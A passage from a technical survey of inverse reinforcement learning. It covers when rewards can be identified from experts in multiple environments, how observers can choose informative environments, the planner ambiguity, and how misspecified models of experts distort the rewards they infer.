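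To compute these angles, a program builds an orthonormal basis for each subspace and multiplies the two resulting matrices. The singular values of the product are the cosines of the angles. θ₂ is about 8.1 degrees for the working and the sticking door, and about 0.37 degrees in the near-failure example with β = 0.01.

Their main theorem turns the angle into a guarantee. Suppose each expert's policy falls short of the optimum for the recovered reward by at most ε̂. Then in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, the policy trained on the recovered reward falls short of the optimum for the true reward by at most

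ε = ε̂ / ( η σ_R sin²(θ₂/2) ).

Here σ_R sets the minimum loss that an error in the reward causes the experts, and 1/η sets the maximum loss that the same error can cause in another environment. Geometrically, each expert confines the true reward to a narrow band around the recovered one. The closer two bands are to parallel, the longer the region where they overlap, and a reward at the far end of that region can be very different from the recovered one. The factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is about 200 for the two houses and nearly 100,000 for the near-failure example.

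The other constants are much larger. For an entropy-regularised expert, the bound includes |A| to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ) and the exponential of 2R/(λ(1 − γ)), where R is the largest reward the observer considers possible. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and R = λ = 1, these two factors multiply to about 2 × 10¹². Using the Tsallis entropy as the bonus for randomness instead removes the exponential dependence on how far ahead the expert looks. The bound shows which pairs of environments to prefer, but it is a poor guide to how many demonstrations a particular problem needs. It covers the worst case, and the number it gives is sufficient but may not be necessary.

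If the experts are not quite optimal for any shared reward, their deviation adds an error to ε̂ that more demonstrations do not reduce. This error comes from the model of the expert, and the same large constants multiply it.

A single expert can also be useful when the new environment is close to the old one. The reward recovered from that expert does not transfer exactly to all nearby environments, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the largest principal angle between the two environments shrinks, and the second accounts for the error in fitting the expert. This agrees with the two-room example, where the sticking door changed the tilted reward's predictions only slightly.

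They tested the main theorem on a grid of 36 cells. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the wind pushed the agent an extra step with probability 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The wind direction is fixed in each environment, whereas in WindyGridworld it is part of the state. Each expert supplied between 10³ and 10⁶ demonstrations of 100 steps. The algorithm trains an agent on the current reward in each environment, then lowers the reward for whatever the agent does more often than the expert and raises it for whatever the agent does less often.

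Stronger winds made θ₂ larger and brought the recovered rewards closer to the true ones. The recovered rewards also worked better in two new environments, one with a south wind and one without wind in which the four actions had swapped directions. The benefit was greater with swapped actions. More demonstrations also helped, but the experiment needed a great many for a reward with only 144 entries. The largest data sets contain 100 million steps per expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute the need for so much data to overfitting and suggest restricting the reward to fewer dimensions.

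### Choosing the environments

If the choice of environments matters this much, a learner that can influence it should do so. In 2017, Amin, Jiang and Singh studied an extreme case in which the learner can set the expert any task and then see the expert's complete policy. According to Rolland and colleagues, such a learner can recover the reward up to a constant.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) considers a learner with a limited set of environments and only a few demonstrations. The learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards and updates it after each demonstration. It chooses the next environment using Bayesian regret, which is how much less a policy earns than the best policy would, averaged over the candidate rewards. For each environment, it finds the lowest regret that any policy can achieve, then picks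 the environment where this value is highest. This avoids wasting demonstrations on uncertainty that doesn't affect any decision, such as the reward in a place that no good policy would visit.

In one example, an expert walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals and avoids squares of lava. A learner that watched only one maze would see the expert go only to the nearest goal, however long it watched. After watching three mazes, chosen one at a time, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava.

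A teacher who knows the reward can choose even better. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, the teacher first picks a small set of environments that together reveal as many constraints on the reward as possible, and then picks the feedback to give in each. The experiments used 50 gridworlds with a shared reward and held back ten for testing. Rewards taught this way led to optimal behaviour in all ten, and to nearly optimal behaviour in a second set of environments with lava. Rewards learned from the same amount of feedback spread at random led to substantial losses. With demonstrations as the feedback, the teacher needed only 4.3 gridworlds on average. An observer who doesn't know the reward cannot select environments this way, so these results show only how much good choices can achieve.

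*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* studies repeated games in which the learner, as leader, commits to a policy and a follower with an unknown reward responds. For example, a wildlife ranger who always patrols the same way learns only how poachers respond to that patrol. In some games, a leader who never varies its policy cannot be sure of learning enough to play well, even from infinitely many rounds.

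The paper's algorithm instead chooses policies that draw informative responses from the follower. After K rounds, the leader's loss from not knowing the follower's reward is at most of order d/√K, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features in that reward. The paper also proves that in some games no method can make the loss shrink faster than 1/√K. Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many rounds, even when the leader chooses its policies well.

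### Acting on the ambiguity that remains

Sometimes the observer must act before resolving the ambiguity, or cannot resolve it at all. Kleine Buening and colleagues' Bayesian regret can also be used to choose a policy then. A policy's expected total is a weighted sum of the rewards it collects, so the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret is optimal for the average of the candidate rewards. They prove that if the lowest achievable regret is zero in every available environment, this average reward transfers to all of them.

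Where regret remains, averaging can still prevent some harmful mistakes. If an agent considers a bonus for sun and an equal bonus for rain equally likely, the two cancel, and it would sacrifice nothing to change the weather. But this caution depends on its initial probabilities. If it had initially thought the bonus for rain slightly more likely, no record of the experts' behaviour would have corrected it, and it would make it rain whenever the sacrifice was small enough.

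## What this says about reading values off behaviour

The rank test applies only if the observer knows how the experts turn their reward into behaviour. Nobody knows this about people, and according to a well-known argument, without this knowledge no amount of observation can reveal what a person values.

### Three ambiguities

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, distinguish three reasons why behaviour does not determine a unique reward. Two come from a 2016 paper by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. One, which is harmless, is that the reward can be multiplied by a positive number or have a constant added to it.

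The reward may also remain unidentified because the observer has seen too few environments. Amin and Singh addressed this by observing optimal behaviour in a class of environments that covers all possible transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues show that two environments can be enough, and the rank test identifies which two.

The remaining ambiguity concerns the planner, which is the rule that turns an agent's reward into behaviour, whether rationally or not. If the observer doesn't know the planner, a strange action may reflect a strange desire or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann write in their abstract that watching the agent in enough environments cannot resolve this, but in the body of the paper they write that it "cannot necessarily" do so. The weaker wording is more accurate because a second environment rules out some explanations.

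### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's complete policy π, which picks one action in each state. A planner p is a function from rewards to policies, and a pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) = π. They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. A planner that outputs π whatever the reward is enough to prove this, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

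To show how harmful this ignorance could be, they use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy a learner adopts, there is some reward under which its regret, or shortfall from the best policy, is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. That largest regret is the gap between the best and worst policies under some reward R. The learner's policy falls short of the best by part of this gap under R and by the rest of it under −R, so one of the two shortfalls must be at least half the gap. This is a worst case over all rewards between −1 and 1, so it matters less to an observer who can dismiss most of them as absurd.

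The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and describe three degenerate pairs that fit any agent:

- an indifferent planner, which outputs π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of one for whatever the agent does and zero for anything else;
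- the greedy pair with both halves negated, so that the planner seeks the lowest immediate reward and the agent's own actions have a reward of minus one.

Given a program for any pair (p, R) that fits, we can get a program for π by adding a short instruction to apply p to R. With a few more lines, that program can produce any of the three degenerate pairs. So the shortest program for each degenerate pair cannot be much longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits.

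We can also negate the true pair (p, R). Let −p be the planner that treats any reward as p treats its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour and has similar length, but has the opposite reward.

### Could simplicity be enough after all?

A preference for simplicity favours the degenerate pairs only if the true pair takes longer to describe, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture it does. They argue that a reasonable account of a person must record the size of every bias, which makes it longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

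One objection is that this shows only that the true pair is complicated. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program for it might work by applying the true planner to the true reward. The degenerate pairs would then contain that program and be slightly longer than the true pair. Another objection is that the argument may prove too much. We could also write physics as a degenerate pair, with empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists every event, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

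This objection can be answered, because the true pair determines both the agent's behaviour and how large its mistake is in every situation. The true pair must therefore be longer than a program for the behaviour alone, unless a short program can work out the mistakes from the behaviour. Nobody has found such a program. The comparison with physics is also imperfect. A physicist who could predict every event, including the results of experiments nobody runs, would have little left to explain, but an observer who could predict a person perfectly would still have to decide which actions were mistakes.

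Neither side has a proof, but the opposite twin is a problem either way. It differs in length from the true pair by a few symbols, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language, so length is a weak basis for deciding whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it.

### The degenerate pairs in a second environment

Armstrong and Mindermann's planner works in a single environment. With several environments, it must take the environment as an input along with the reward, and the degenerate planner-reward pairs then fare differently.

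The greedy planner uses only immediate reward, so if the reward is the same in both environments, it produces the same behaviour in both. But an expert with the tilted reward stays in room 1 with probability 0.8 when the door works and 0.769 when it sticks, so no greedy planner with a shared reward fits both environments. The negated greedy pair fails for the same reason. Letting the reward depend on which house the expert is in would make both pairs fit, but then the experts would no longer share a reward.

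No observation contradicts the indifferent planner, because it can list what the expert does in each environment, however many there are. It is still a poor theory, because it gives no reason to expect any particular behaviour in a house where nobody has observed the expert.

The opposite twin survives too, and it predicts the expert's behaviour in new environments as well as the true pair does. Multiplying the one-expert formula by −1 gives

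−r(s,a) = (−λ) log π(a|s) + (−v(s)) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) (−v(s')).

This is the same formula with the signs of the reward, the values and λ reversed. A negative λ describes an expert that minimises its discounted total. The matrix M doesn't contain λ, so the rank test gives the same result. The right-hand side b and the solution both change sign, so the leftover equations still hold.

In the two-room house, the negated tilted reward with λ = −1 exactly predicts both experts' observed probabilities. But an agent trained in the first house to maximise that reward, with the usual λ = 1, would stay in room 1 with probability 0.23 instead of 0.8.

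We can exclude the twin just by assuming that λ is positive, which means that the experts seek their reward instead of avoiding it. Hardly anyone would dispute this assumption, but the experts' behaviour provides no evidence for it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share many of them because they often agree about what others want.

Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows how a normative assumption and a second environment work together. Alice has a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the two cards. The two rewards are exact opposites. They accept in a footnote that in practice we could tell which reward she has by watching her play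 when she knows Bob's hand. If she then calls a bet she is sure to lose, she wants Bob to win, provided that she is trying to get what she wants.

### When the assumptions are wrong

Besides a positive λ, the multi-expert result requires the observer to know the rest of the planner and the experts' discount factors. It also requires the experts to have true beliefs about their environments and to share one reward that doesn't change. The observer may not be able to tell from the data if one of these assumptions is false.

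Suppose both experts have the tilted reward, but the second hasn't noticed that its door sticks. It behaves as if the door worked, and stays with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. The two policies are identical, so b is zero and the only solutions are constant values. The method returns the level reward, and the leftover equation holds exactly. The same is true for any pair of environments that passes the rank test. If the experts behave identically because one of them has missed the difference between the environments, the method returns the logarithm of their action probabilities, whatever their true reward is.

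A wrong discount factor can be just as hard to notice. Suppose the experts have the tilted reward and true beliefs, and discount at 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.9. The leftover equation still holds, because in this example it doesn't depend on the discount factor. The recovered reward reproduces both experts' behaviour, but it gets their preferences in room 1 the wrong way round:

| | True reward (γ = 0.5) | Recovered reward (γ = 0.9 assumed) |
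|---|---|---|
| Staying in room 1 | 0.277 | −0.053 |
| Switching out of room 1 | −0.609 | 0.089 |
| Staying in room 2 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Switching out of room 2 | −1.193 | −2.222 |

The observer overestimates how much the experts care about the future, so it has to assume a larger difference in value between the rooms to explain how they respond to the sticking door. It then has to explain why they ever leave the better room.

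Experts with different rewards can also appear to share one, as an earlier example showed. The leftover equations still hold if the difference between their rewards is the sum of a potential shaping in the first environment and one in the second. In the two-room house, such differences span three of the four dimensions of possible rewards. In these cases, the recovered reward explains each expert's behaviour in that expert's environment but may be neither expert's true reward.

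The assumption of a shared reward can fail even when the experts have identical tastes. If both enjoy walking through the doorway, the one with the sticking door gets that pleasure only half as often when it tries to switch, so its average reward for switching is lower, even though r(s,a) is supposed to be the same in both houses. In this case, the leftover equation would reveal the problem.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which mistakes about a single expert are harmless. They count a mistake as harmless if the inferred reward ranks all policies in the expert's environment as the true reward does, whatever the true reward is. They prove that when an observer assumes an entropy-regularised expert with weight λ, the inferred reward meets this condition if and only if the expert is entropy-regularised with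 some positive weight. That weight may differ from λ and may even depend on the reward.

With two experts, a wrong weight is harmless if both experts have the same one, because it only rescales the reward. But unequal weights can determine whether any shared reward fits both experts. In the earlier example, where the second expert stays with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, no shared reward fit when both weights were 1. If the second expert's weight is 0.631 instead, a shared reward fits both exactly. An observer who doesn't know the weights can therefore explain away a contradiction by adjusting them.

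Skalse and Abate also prove that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can lead to a very large error in the reward. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where opposite rewards are 1 apart. As long as actions affect what happens next, no bound below 0.5 holds for every reward. This happens with rewards that consist almost entirely of potential shaping. Shaping that cancels under one discount factor doesn't quite cancel under another, and the remainder can outweigh the part of the reward that matters.

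Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors in the transition probabilities, but it relies on rewards that depend on the next state, which Rolland and colleagues exclude. Both results describe worst cases. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of the expert led to large errors, but more accurate models reduced them.

Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't behave like their idealised experts. They reply that the test also covers other strongly convex functions, but leave open whether this flexibility captures real behaviour better. It allows for many patterns of randomness, but the observer must still know which function applies, and every planner in this family seeks its reward with true beliefs. A person who pays more for chocolate because of an irrelevant number does not obviously fit any of these planners.

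### Bringing in evidence from elsewhere

Recent work fills some of these gaps with information that behaviour alone does not provide. Rawat and Rust describe the standard assumption about beliefs in economics, rational expectations, under which people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The observer can then estimate those beliefs by counting how often each outcome occurs.

Sometimes it is more plausible to assume that the reward is known. In a 2025 study cited by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues examine where professional tennis players choose to serve. They set the reward at one for winning the game and zero for losing it, restrict the form the servers' beliefs can take, and infer what the servers believe about their chances with each serve. This works because tennis has a clear objective, which is missing when we want to learn someone's values.

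An observer may need to assume less about the discount factor. According to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that an observer can infer both rewards and discount factors from the behaviour of experts with different planning horizons. The experts must still share a reward, and the observer must still know everything else about how they plan.

Another gap is attention. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who choose between two options, such as two answers from a chatbot. The log-odds of choosing option i over option j are

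η + β(R_i − R_j),

where β ≥ 0 measures how much attention the person pays to the difference in reward, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first option. Both can vary from one comparison to the next. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the choices exactly. An even split may therefore mean that the options are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to see.

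If we assume that there are no defaults, we can tell from the choices which option in each pair is better, but not by how much. Even this requires us to assume that attention is not negative, which fixes the sign just as assuming a positive λ does.

Xing proposes measuring the process of choosing as well as its result. In an earlier experiment that he reanalyses, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but the response time carried some. To infer values this way, we would have to assume that response times reflect differences in value similarly, whereas in the experiment the researchers set the right answer themselves.

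A more direct approach is to learn how behaviour relates to reward from cases where the reward is known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on many tasks, each with examples of behaviour and the true reward in a sample of states. The network then predicts the reward from new behaviour without a model of the planner. They prove that with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the prediction approaches the probability-weighted average of the rewards that could have produced the behaviour.

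They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a goal. The demonstrations showed the arm reaching towards the goal without picking anything up. Agents trained on the inferred rewards covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for agents trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress. In a simpler reaching task, the method also worked when the demonstrations consistently reached for the wrong place, including the mirror image of the goal. The network could not have learned from behaviour alone that the demonstrations were reversed. It could learn this because its training data included the true rewards.

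The added assumption is that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. For people, the known rewards would probably come from tasks set by an experimenter, such as moving a cup to a marked spot. We would then have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue what they care about most, and we couldn't check this because nobody knows the true reward in those cases.
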